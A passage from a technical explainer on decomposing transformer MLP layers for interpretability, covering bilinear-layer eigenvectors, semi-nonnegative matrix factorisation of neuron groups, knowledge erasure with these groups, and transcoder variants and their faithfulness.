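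The SVD also returns at most as many pieces as the matrix has dimensions, so it cannot list all the features of a layer that uses superposition. When two singular values are close, their vectors are unstable, meaning a small change to the matrix can rotate them a lot. For example, the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has singular vectors along the axes. Changing the two zeros to 0.01 rotates these vectors by 32 degrees, although the matrix does almost the same thing.

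Sharkey also points out that the SVD ignores the data. A direction that the matrix stretches a lot matters little if real inputs rarely vary along it. He suggests taking singular vectors of the layer's outputs on real data instead, or looking for directions that are as statistically independent as possible, because few of those are likely to be strongly active at once.

In an attention head, a singular pair at least includes both an input direction and an output direction. There is no nonlinearity between the matrix that reads information from a position and the one that writes it to the residual stream, so one can multiply the two matrices and decompose the product. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

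An MLP layer has a nonlinearity between its two matrices, so the effects of the pieces of W_in add up before the nonlinearity but not after it. The same is true of the effects of input features. A singular vector of W_in shows which input direction the neurons are collectively most sensitive to, but it doesn't give that direction its own output vector.

### Bilinear layers

The problem goes away in the bilinear layers that Sharkey proposed. They are gated layers without the Swish or GELU, so neuron a has the activation (w_a · x)(v_a · x), where w_a and v_a are its two read vectors. If p_a is its output vector, the layer's output along any chosen direction u is

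Σ_a (u · p_a)(w_a · x)(v_a · x) = xᵀ Q x, with Q = Σ_a (u · p_a) w_a v_aᵀ

Q says how strongly each pair of input coordinates contributes to the output along u. Since xᵀ Q x and xᵀ Qᵀ x are the same number, one can replace Q with the average of Q and Qᵀ, which is symmetric. Every symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors e_i at right angles to one another. (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only scales, by a factor λ_i called the eigenvalue.) If they have length 1, then

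xᵀ Q x = Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)²

Each eigenvector is a detector with a squared response, and its eigenvalue determines how much that response adds to or subtracts from the output along u. The output along u has no terms that mix two eigenvectors.

The simplest case is a layer that computes x₁ · x₂. Its symmetric matrix has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. For the input (3, 2), the first eigenvector contributes 6.25 and the second −0.25, which add up to 6. The same identity gave the sum and difference detectors for gated neurons, but here it is exact for every input.

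Squaring removes the sign, so x and −x produce the same response. The eigendecomposition also forces the detectors to be orthogonal. For example, x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)² is a sum of two squared detectors, (1, 0) and (1, 1), but these are not orthogonal, so the eigendecomposition returns (0.85, 0.53) and (0.53, −0.85) instead.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained bilinear networks to recognise handwritten digits and used each digit's score as the output direction. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were far from zero. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. Retraining the network gave similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In an earlier paper,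 *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

A stronger test used a task with a known answer. The network had to detect whether an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its negative (the same image with light and dark swapped). The decomposition gave one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed the required similarity. Pearce and colleagues could see this from the weights alone. The task suits the method unusually well because a squared detector responds the same way to a pattern and its opposite.

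A single eigenvector can still be misleading on its own. In the earlier paper, the images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that detects a horizontal line in the middle of the image probably cancels this response. Another eigenvector for the digit 1 responded to 1s with one slant at one end of its direction and to 1s with a different slant at the other end.

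In language models, the method needs meaningful output directions. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders and found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the predicted next token after "not". Approximations built from a few eigenvectors also correlated well with many other output features. Without such directions, one can apply the SVD to the whole table, with output coordinates as rows and pairs of input coordinates as columns. This gives a set of output directions, each with its own matrix to decompose.

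Going back through several layers is harder because each eigenvector in one layer becomes an output direction for the layer before it, so the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg think this approach is unlikely to be useful on its own for realistic models with attention.

The main drawback is that the model has to be bilinear. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers performed as well as SwiGLU layers given the same training time, and slightly worse given the same amount of data. The restriction therefore seems minor for new models, but this doesn't help with existing ones. The earlier paper gives evidence that a little fine-tuning can convert the language model TinyLlama-1.1B to a bilinear model, with a loss close to that expected from training one from scratch. The eigenvectors then explain the converted model, which may not compute its answers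 in the same way as the original.

### Groups of neurons that are active together

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) works on ordinary MLP layers because it starts after the nonlinearity. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, record the neurons' activations on many tokens and put them in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. They then look for two smaller matrices such that

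A ≈ Z Y, with every entry of Y at least zero

Each column z of Z is a weighted group of neurons, and the matching row of Y gives how strongly the group is present at each token. The entries of Y can't be negative, so groups can only add to one another. As *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) explains, other methods solve the same problem under different constraints. Principal component analysis requires orthogonal directions, and k-means clustering assigns each example to a single group. Ordinary nonnegative factorisation also forbids negative entries in Z, which doesn't suit activations that can be negative.

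Nonnegativity is not enough to settle the choice. For two groups with strengths y₁ and y₂,

y₁ z₁ + y₂ z₂ = y₁ (z₁ − z₂) + (y₁ + y₂) z₂

and the new strengths, y₁ and y₁ + y₂, are still nonnegative. What favours the first version is a second rule, which allows each group only a few neurons. The difference z₁ − z₂ usually involves more neurons than either group alone. Shafran and colleagues keep the largest 1% of weights in each group, which leaves about 92 of the 9,216 neurons in a layer of Gemma 2 2B.

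The algorithm starts from random numbers and repeats these steps:

1. With Y fixed, find the best Z by least squares.
2. In each column of Z, set all but the largest 1% of entries (ignoring sign) to zero.
3. With Z fixed, multiply each entry of Y by a positive factor that raises it if the current reconstruction has too little of that group and lowers it if there is too much.

Multiplying by positive factors keeps Y nonnegative. With one group z = (1, 1) and one token with activations (3, 1), each update multiplies the group's strength y by √(4 / 2y), where 4 is the dot product of z with the activations and 2 is the dot product of z with itself. Starting from y = 1, the strength goes to 1.41, then 1.68, then 1.83, and approaches 2, the best fit. Rescaling Y and Z after each round doesn't change their product, so the fit stays the same.

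A group's write direction is the sum of its neurons' output vectors, weighted by z. Since W_out is linear, a group with strength y contributes exactly y · W_out z to the reconstructed output. Summing the neurons' detectors with the same weights gives a read direction, usually written W_in z. Moving the input along this direction raises the weighted sum of the neurons' inputs fastest, but the input's dot product with it does not alone determine the group's strength, which also depends on the nonlinearity and on how the other groups share the same activations. Gated neurons have two read vectors, and a single W_in z leaves one of them out.

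The approximation can distort a layer's output more than its activations. The earlier three-neuron layer had activations (2, 3, 0) and output (3, 3). The group z = (1, 1, 0) reads (2, 1) and writes (1, 2). Its best strength is 2.5, which gives activations (2.5, 2.5, 0) and output (2.5, 5). The error is 20% of the length of the activation vector but 49% of the length of the output, because the factorisation ignores how long the output vectors are and whether they cancel.

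### How the groups compare with sparse autoencoders

Shafran and colleagues factorised activations on 200 sentences written to illustrate 20 concepts. They compared 100 groups per layer with 100 features from public sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, and with small autoencoders they trained on the same sentences. A language model described each feature, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, more than 75% of the groups matched the fitting sentences better than the others. The groups did about as well as the public autoencoders and better than the small ones.

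They then amplified each feature while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model scored the continuations for fluency and for how clearly they expressed the concept. The groups did better than both kinds of autoencoder in every layer tested. The groups also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral texts from the average on texts about the concept. But the effects were modest. In Llama, the groups' average combined score peaked at 0.45 out of 2.

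The comparison with the small autoencoders is less informative than it looks because they were trained on only 200 sentences, and Shafran and colleagues report that the training was unstable. The public autoencoders were at a disadvantage because their features came from a random sample, while the groups came from sentences about clear concepts. Shafran and colleagues also tested fewer than 500 groups per layer. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise calls SNMF competitive in small evaluations and notes that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

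The groups for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons exclusive to its day. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's exclusive neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the logits of nearly all the other days. A core neuron would look polysemantic, or at best vague, on its own, but its role is clear once one knows which other neurons are active with it.

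### Using the directions to erase knowledge

Erasing a topic from a model is a practical test of whether these groups matter. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) factorised each layer's activations on 300 Wikipedia sentences about a topic, such as Harry Potter, and 300 neutral ones. They kept the groups that were at least twice as active on words found only in the topic sentences as on words found only in the neutral ones, then had a language model check that these groups fitted the topic. One group for Harry Potter was most active on words such as "Ministry", "Sorting" and "owls".

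For the neurons in each chosen group, they removed the read direction from the detectors and the write direction from the output vectors. If r is the read direction scaled to length 1, a detector k becomes

k − δ (k · r) r

With δ = 1, the detector no longer responds to r. Larger values reverse its response, which often erased more. Editing only the detectors tended to work better than editing only the output vectors. Suslik and colleagues still edited both, because editing only the detectors would leave the information in the output vectors in the model.

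The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged over five topics. Guessing would give 25%. "Relearning" means fine-tuning the edited model on text that covers the topic but doesn't contain the answers. RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for the topic towards random ones, and CRISP fine-tunes the model to suppress sparse autoencoder features.

| Method | Topic, after erasure | Topic, after relearning | Similar topics, after erasure |
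|---|---|---|---|
| SNMF | 45.0% | 54.2% | 74.0% |
| SNMF and embedding edits | 31.9% | 40.8% | 76.5% |
| CRISP | 32.6% | 74.2% | 69.9% |
| RMU | 23.0% | 67.9% | 75.5% |

SNMF erased the least at first, but relearning restored only 9 points, compared with 45 for RMU. This suggests that the group edits removed information from the weights, whereas RMU mostly made it harder to access. Editing the token embeddings as well, using a related factorisation, strengthened the erasure, so the MLP groups evidently didn't contain all of the model's information about a topic.

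The edits were not very precise either. Across the study's 18 topics, SNMF alone lowered Llama's accuracy on similar topics from 92.4% to 75.1%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.0% to 58.7%. The directions clearly affect what the model can recall, but other knowledge also depends on them.

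## Training a sparse replacement for the layer

Matrix factorisation can only regroup a layer's existing neurons. Another approach is to train a second, much wider network to produce the same outputs as the layer while keeping nearly all of its own units inactive on any one input. The new units can respond to patterns that no single neuron detects, although Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of them match single neurons anyway. The sum over units is no longer exact, and its accuracy depends on the training.

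### How a transcoder works

A transcoder replaces one MLP layer and has the same form as a ReLU layer. In the version that Dunefsky and colleagues trained, feature i has the activation

z_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

and the transcoder's output is

TC(x) = b + z_1(x) d_1 + z_2(x) d_2 + …

Here x is the MLP layer's input vector. The detector for feature i is e_i, which is row i of the first weight matrix, the encoder, and its bias is c_i. The feature's output vector is d_i, which is column i of the second weight matrix, the decoder.

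To train a transcoder, researchers freeze the language model, run it on text and record the layer's input and output at each position. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) mentions training runs of up to billions of tokens. The training then adjusts the transcoder's weights to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ (z_1(x) + z_2(x) + …)

The first term is the error in the output, and the second is the same sparsity penalty that sparse autoencoders use. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse fit.

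A small example is a layer with two ReLU neurons and no biases. Their detectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their output vectors are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). If the layer only receives the three inputs in the table, a transcoder with three features can reproduce its outputs exactly, using one feature at a time. Each feature's output vector is the layer's output in the corresponding row.

| Input | Active neurons | Active feature | Output |
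|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | First | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | (2, 1) |
| (0, 1) | Second | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | (−1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | Both | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | (1, 2) |

The third feature lowers the penalty because it produces the combined output of two neurons. It also makes the layer easier to understand only if (1, 1) is a single pattern rather than two patterns that happen to occur together. The transcoder matches the layer only on the inputs in the table. At (2, 0), the layer outputs (4, 2), but the transcoder outputs (5, 4) because the third feature also switches on.

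### Keeping most features inactive

The L1 penalty in the formula above removes features that shouldn't be active, but it also weakens the ones that should be. Suppose a feature's output vector has length 1 and the best activation for some input is 3. With λ = 1, the loss is (3 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 2.5.

Training could also shrink the penalty without changing a ReLU unit's contribution, by scaling its detector down and its output vector up by the same factor. Fixing the length of the output vectors prevents this, as does multiplying each activation by the length of its output vector in the penalty.

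Two newer activation functions avoid the weakening. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Its training still needs a penalty to limit the number of active features. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. For the values 3, 1.2, 0.4 and −1, ReLU keeps the first three, JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 keeps the first two, and TopK with k = 1 keeps only the first. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists ReLU for Dunefsky and colleagues' GPT-2 transcoders, JumpReLU for the public collection Gemma Scope and TopK for Llama Scope.

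### Reading the layer's input instead of its output

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the layer's output y minimises ‖y − SAE(y)‖², whereas a transcoder (TC) minimises ‖y − TC(x)‖². The two networks can otherwise be identical, but only the transcoder's detectors take the layer's input, x.

The transcoder has the harder task, since it never sees the vector it has to produce. It might still find better features, but in an ordinary model nobody knows the right features to compare them with. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) therefore built a five-layer language model whose neurons can serve as the right features. They trained it on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active at each position contribute to the output. These neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Given a written description of a neuron, a language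 model could tell which texts activate it with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time. For every true output vector, they found the closest learned one. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, while random directions would give about 0.24. The transcoder also had a lower reconstruction error, 1% compared with 3.8% for the SAE.

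The SAE could have learned the true output vectors, because every output is a sum of eight of them. Korznikov and colleagues think it instead learned other directions that reconstruct the outputs well but don't reflect how the layer works. The transcoder has fewer such alternatives, since its features must also activate on the right inputs.

The test suits transcoders because the layer has exactly the form of one, whereas an ordinary layer's output may not be a sum of a few meaningful vectors at all. The transcoder kept its lead with 4 or 16 active features and with two other sparsity rules. However, its best matches had an average cosine of only 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees, even though it had the right number of features, the right sparsity and an error of only 1%. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a transcoder has found the layer's own units.

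Korznikov and colleagues also ran the process in reverse, training an ordinary dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse ones. The dense layer's error was 7.8%, and its neurons became polysemantic. It took about 150 sparse neurons to account for 80% of a typical dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined units that help predict body parts, verbs and expressions of time. These results fit the idea behind transcoders, that a narrow dense layer can act as a compressed version of a wide sparse one, but they don't prove that ordinary layers work this way.

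### The first evaluation on language models

Dunefsky and colleagues published the first thorough evaluation of transcoders in 2024. They used GPT-2 Small (120 million parameters) and two open Pythia models (410 million and 1.4 billion). For each model, they trained SAEs and transcoders with a range of sparsity penalties, replaced the layer's output with the output of each one, and measured how much worse the model predicted 3.2 million tokens of web text. At the same average number of active features, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. However, they had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have made the SAEs perform worse.

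They also judged 100 features from Pythia-410M without knowing which method each came from. The SAE in this test read the layer's input, like the transcoder, so that the two sets of detectors were comparable.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pattern | 41 | 38 |
| Possible pattern | 8 | 8 |
| No pattern | 1 | 4 |

These differences are small enough to be chance. A larger difference was that, among the features with a clear pattern, sixteen of the SAE's seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder's.

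Dunefsky and colleagues' main case study used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", after which GPT-2 Small assigns higher probability to two-digit numbers greater than 37. Earlier researchers had found that MLP layer 10 is important for this behaviour. Dunefsky and colleagues ran a transcoder for that layer on all 100 prompts of this form and examined the three features whose activations varied most. Each feature's detector responded to years in a certain range, and its output vector raised the logits of later years and lowered those of earlier ones.

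They next kept only the features that varied most, set the rest to zero, and did the same with the layer's neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the features preserved more of the behaviour than the neurons did, and a handful of features preserved most of it. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, because it raised the logits of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder didn't quite match the original layer. The comparison may also be unfair to neurons, since the ones that vary most aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. Arora and colleagues later needed far fewer neurons for verb agreement when they chose them with a better method of assigning credit.

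### Adding a linear path

A transcoder with few active features has trouble with simple computations that involve many directions at once. If a layer halved its 768-dimensional input, its output could vary in 768 independent directions. A transcoder with 32 active features can output only combinations of 32 vectors at a time. Its Jacobian is then a sum of at most 32 outer products, so it responds to small input changes in at most 32 independent directions.

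Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, address this with a skip transcoder, which adds a learned matrix S that acts on every input:

f(x) = b + z_1(x) d_1 + z_2(x) d_2 + … + S x

In the example, S could do all the halving, leaving only the nonlinear part to the sparse features. Paulo and colleagues trained skip transcoders with TopK on 8 billion tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on the layer's outputs. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rose when each one replaced the layer. It also shows a detection score, which measures how accurately a language model, given a feature's description, could identify the texts that activate the feature. Guessing would score about 50%.

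| Model and number of active features | Loss increase: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Detection: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Pythia-410M, 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% | 72.7% | – | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% | 71.7% | – | 79.4% |
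| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% | 75.8% | – | 79.6% |

Skip transcoders did best on both measures in every row. Plain transcoders had more interpretable features than SAEs but raised the loss more, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues had found plain transcoders at least as accurate as SAEs. The plain transcoder's loss also went up when it could use 64 features instead of 32, which should have made the task easier. Its training may have gone badly, so we can't tell from these two rows whether plain transcoders or SAEs are more accurate.

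The detection scores cover only the sparse features. Nobody scored the interpretability of the matrix S, which contributes at every position. Paulo and colleagues leave its analysis to future work and suggest using its singular value decomposition, which has the limitations described in the previous section. Still, S is the same for every input, so it is probably easier to study than the errors of a plain transcoder, which vary with the input.

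### One detector with an output vector for every later layer

Transcoders for neighbouring layers often contain nearly the same feature, each copy strengthening what the one before it wrote. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, merge such copies with a cross-layer transcoder. A feature in layer m reads the residual stream there, as before, but it has a separate output vector for the MLP in its own layer and for every later MLP. The reconstruction of the MLP output in layer n is

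ŷ_n = Σ_{m≤n} Σ_i a_{m,i} d_{m,i→n}

where a_{m,i} is the activation of feature i in layer m and d_{m,i→n} is its output vector for layer n. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus the penalty

λ Σ tanh(c · ‖d_{m,i}‖ · a_{m,i})

Here ‖d_{m,i}‖ is the length of the feature's output vectors joined into one vector, and c is a constant. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. The penalty therefore approximately counts the active features and does little to shrink strong activations.

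On the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which every feature stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in layer 1. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs for a similar prompt, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. Shorter paths are easier to follow, and a single missing feature is less likely to break them. But if the model does build its answer over seven layers, the shorter path omits those steps. A later section covers this kind of misrepresentation.

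Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7%.

They also replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model at once. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. The original was right but less than 80% confident on all of these prompts, so the figure would presumably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. The test is also demanding because errors build up across layers. An error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the transcoder was not trained on such altered inputs. Ordinary transcoders with the same total number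 of features did worse, and the model's own neurons did worse still when only the strongly active ones were counted.

The extra output vectors increase the compute needed for training. A cross-layer transcoder has about L/2 times as many decoder weights as a set of ordinary transcoders with the same number of features, where L is the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,800 hours. They found that, for the same training compute, cross-layer transcoders were as good as ordinary ones on some measures and better on others. Academic groups can train smaller ones. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 40 GPU-hours for GPT-2 and 140 for Llama 3.2 1B. Both transcoders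 left about a quarter of the variance unexplained.

### Sharing the active features across layers

With TopK, a cross-layer transcoder would normally have the same number of active features in every layer, even though some layers are much harder to imitate than others. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead sets one total for all layers. For each token, it scores every feature by multiplying its activation by the combined length of its output vectors, then keeps the highest-scoring features across all layers. Geva and colleagues ranked neurons by the same kind of product.

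The test used Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, with 32,768 features per layer and a total of 360 active features per token. One of the alternatives, BatchTopK, also shares its total across the tokens of a training batch, so it needs fixed thresholds after training, when there is no batch to compare with. "Dead" features had stopped activating by the end of training. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the predicted token that passes only through features, not reconstruction errors.

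| Method | Active features | Variance unexplained | Dead features | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK, equal number per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| BatchTopK, shared across layers | 289 | 29.0% | – | 0.578 |
| TopK, shared across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

Most of the improvement over JumpReLU comes from TopK itself, since sharing lowers the error by only another 0.6 percentage points. JumpReLU's result also depends heavily on the tuning of its penalty. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active features and ended up with 452. The benefit of sharing is clearer in the replacement score and in the hardest layers. Sharing lowered the error by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in layers 15 to 19, where it was above 40% with an equal number of active features per layer. Most layers from 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 active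 features instead of 10, while the last layer received fewer than one on average. The last nine layers got slightly worse as a result.

Fixing the total number of active features per token also makes training faster, because the GPUs can exchange and process only those features. In Zhuo and colleagues' setup, each training step took about a third as long. Doubling the number of features in the transcoder lowered the error by only about 11%. If that rate continued beyond the sizes they tested, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features.

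### Units that write through a matrix

This slow progress may be partly because a feature with a fixed output vector can do very little by itself. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found separate features for combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues accept that treating addition as a lookup table like this is accurate in some sense, but argue that it misses structure in the model. They expect that covering everything a model does this way would take an astronomical number of features.

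Their alternative, abbreviated MOLT, keeps the detector but replaces the output vector with a matrix:

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

Here φ is a nonlinearity like ReLU, and training keeps most of the terms at zero on any one input. The detector e_t determines whether transform t is active. If it is, V_t computes r dot products with the input, where r is the transform's rank, and U_t maps the results to an output. Lindsey and colleagues got their best results from a mixture of ranks between 32 and 512, with twice as many transforms each time the rank halved.

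A transcoder feature always makes the same contribution at a given activation, but a transform can make different ones because it has no single output vector. For example, if the detector is (1, 1), the threshold is 0 and the matrix swaps the two coordinates, the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) both give an activation of 3, but the transform adds (3, 6) for the first and (6, 3) for the second.

One can recover read and write directions by splitting the matrix into rank-one pieces. If v_j is row j of V_t and u_j is column j of U_t, the transform adds

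Σ_j φ(e_t · x − b_t) (v_j · x) u_j

Each term is a gated neuron with gate vector e_t, linear input vector v_j and output vector u_j, so a transform of rank r is a set of r gated neurons that share one gate. As with any other matrix, the decomposition into these terms isn't unique. Training determines what the transform does as a whole and when it is active, but not which individual directions to split it into.

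On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had a lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same number of active units that were trained with 1,024 times as much computation. Counting active units favours MOLTs, since a transform of rank 32 counts as one unit but has about as many weights as 32 transcoder features. Lindsey and colleagues matched the total number of parameters in the MOLTs and transcoders, but not the number in use at a time.

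On the 18-layer model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were substantially more similar to the original layer's than the transcoders' were, and larger transcoders' Jacobians were less similar than smaller ones'. One would expect this if the layer responds to many directions at once, because the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed its number of active features.

The conditions that activate a transform seem about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature. One transform was active on full stops and another on Spanish text. It is harder to tell what a transform does, because describing its inputs and outputs requires features for both, for example from SAEs. Some results looked redundant, such as a "France" feature that activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform. Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

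Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed a similar design called Mixture of Decoders. It first computes the activations z of an ordinary dense hidden layer, with as many neurons as the original MLP. It then applies a sparse mixture of matrices, or "experts", to z:

MxD(x) = Σ_n a_n(x) W_n z, with W_n = diag(c_n) D

All but a few of the coefficients a_n are zero. Every expert shares the matrix D, and diag(c_n) multiplies each output coordinate by the matching entry of c_n. One can therefore write the whole layer as

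MxD(x) = (Σ_n a_n(x) c_n) ⊙ (D z)

If D z = (2, −1) and the only active expert has coefficient 1 and c = (0.5, 3), the output is (1, −3).

Sharing D greatly reduces the number of parameters. For the smallest version of GPT-2, Oldfield and colleagues used 21,490 experts. Storing a separate matrix for each would take about 51 billion parameters, while their entire layer has 37.7 million. They also prove that each expert's matrix has the same rank as D if c_n has no zero entries, so even a single active expert can write in as many directions as the original layer.

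Oldfield and colleagues tested the design on four models with up to 3 billion parameters. It raised the models' prediction loss less than transcoders or skip transcoders did at every level of sparsity, and its reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. Single experts were about as good as transcoder features at recognising known categories, such as the topic of a news article, and at steering the models' text when amplified.

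But only the experts' coefficients are sparse. The vector D z is the output of an ordinary dense layer, and each expert just rescales its coordinates. Oldfield and colleagues found that one expert usually learns a transformation common to all inputs, and the other active experts adjust it. They could also train the layer without a common expert, with a small loss of accuracy. The dense part remains either way, so it is not surprising that the layer imitates another dense layer well. The coefficients can show that an expert for some topic is active, but explaining the particular vector it outputs still requires working through the dense neurons. The GPT-2 version has 3,072 of them, as many as the layer it replaces.

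## When a replacement gets the same output by a different route

A transcoder can closely match a layer's outputs without being mechanistically faithful, that is, without computing them the way the layer does. The three-feature transcoder in the previous section, for instance, was exact on its training inputs but wrong at (2, 0). Ameisen and colleagues point out that even zero error on the training data wouldn't guarantee faithfulness, because the replacement could be a different function that agrees with the layer only on those data.

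Olah argues that this risk arose when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder models a representation, so if its features are easy to interpret and add up to the recorded vector, they are a valid description of what the vector contains. They may make the model's computation hard to follow, but they won't mislead anyone about it. A transcoder models a computation, so each of its units implies that a certain pattern in the input causes a certain change in the output, which can be false even when the error is tiny. This contrast slightly understates the risk with autoencoders, since researchers often treat their features as the model's own variables too.

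A wrong mechanism should show up most clearly on unfamiliar inputs, but most evaluations use ordinary text. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* tests inputs close to ordinary text by replacing words with synonyms and considering the whole region spanned by the resulting vectors at each layer of GPT-2. An automated attack searches this region for the largest difference between the layer's output and the transcoder's, and a formal proof gives an upper bound on that difference. Both figures rise in the later layers, but they are absolute differences, so larger outputs there may explain part of the rise. The method tests whether outputs stay close over a wider set of inputs. The paper calls this a test of faithfulness, but while a faithful transcoder should pass, an unfaithful one could too.

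### The absolute-value layer

Olah built a toy model in which a transcoder learns a mechanism that the original layer doesn't have. The layer takes the absolute value of each coordinate, which two ReLU units per coordinate compute exactly:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

If x_i = −0.4, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained with the tanh penalty, which roughly counts active features, finds almost exactly these units. One trained with the ordinary L1 penalty learns duplicate units and gives a messier result.

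Olah then made a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra unit that contributes

p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

This unit detects p and writes p, and Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The detectors of the units for the first three coordinates also rotated, so that those units stay off at p. The original layer processes p like any other input, so someone who read the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorised p.

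With λ = 1 and b = 2, an input of p gives p · x = 3, so the activation is 1 and the unit writes p. Other inputs rarely activate it, because their first three coordinates must add up to more than 2. If each coordinate is nonzero a tenth of the time, only about one random input in 48,000 meets this condition.

The datapoint feature benefits the transcoder only because of the sparsity penalty, since the layer's ordinary units already reproduce its output perfectly. Three of those units are active at p, and the datapoint feature replaces all three. A penalty that counts active features therefore falls from 3 to 1, and even an L1 penalty weighted by the length of the output vectors falls from 3 to √3, about 1.73. If p is repeated often enough to make up 5% of the data, the datapoint feature saves an average of 0.1 active features per input. Without repetition, the transcoder would hardly ever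 use it. When Olah varied the sparsity penalty and the amount of repetition, their product determined whether datapoint features formed.

The change causes errors on other inputs. A detector such as (1, −½, −½, 0, …) gives 0 at p and correctly gives 0.6 for the input (0.6, 0, 0, …), but for (0.6, 0.4, 0, …) it gives 0.4 instead of 0.6. Such errors will remain after training if the benefit at p outweighs them. Larger errors appear on inputs that training never covers. With the weights above, the input 2p produces (4, 4, 4) in the first three coordinates instead of (2, 2, 2), and 0.6p produces (0, 0, 0).

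Language models memorise some text, and a datapoint feature correctly describes that memorisation. Finding such a feature in a real transcoder therefore doesn't show an error unless we can also show that the layer hasn't memorised that text. But the conditions that produce false datapoint features are presumably common, since training text is full of repeated licences and other boilerplate.

### Matching the Jacobian

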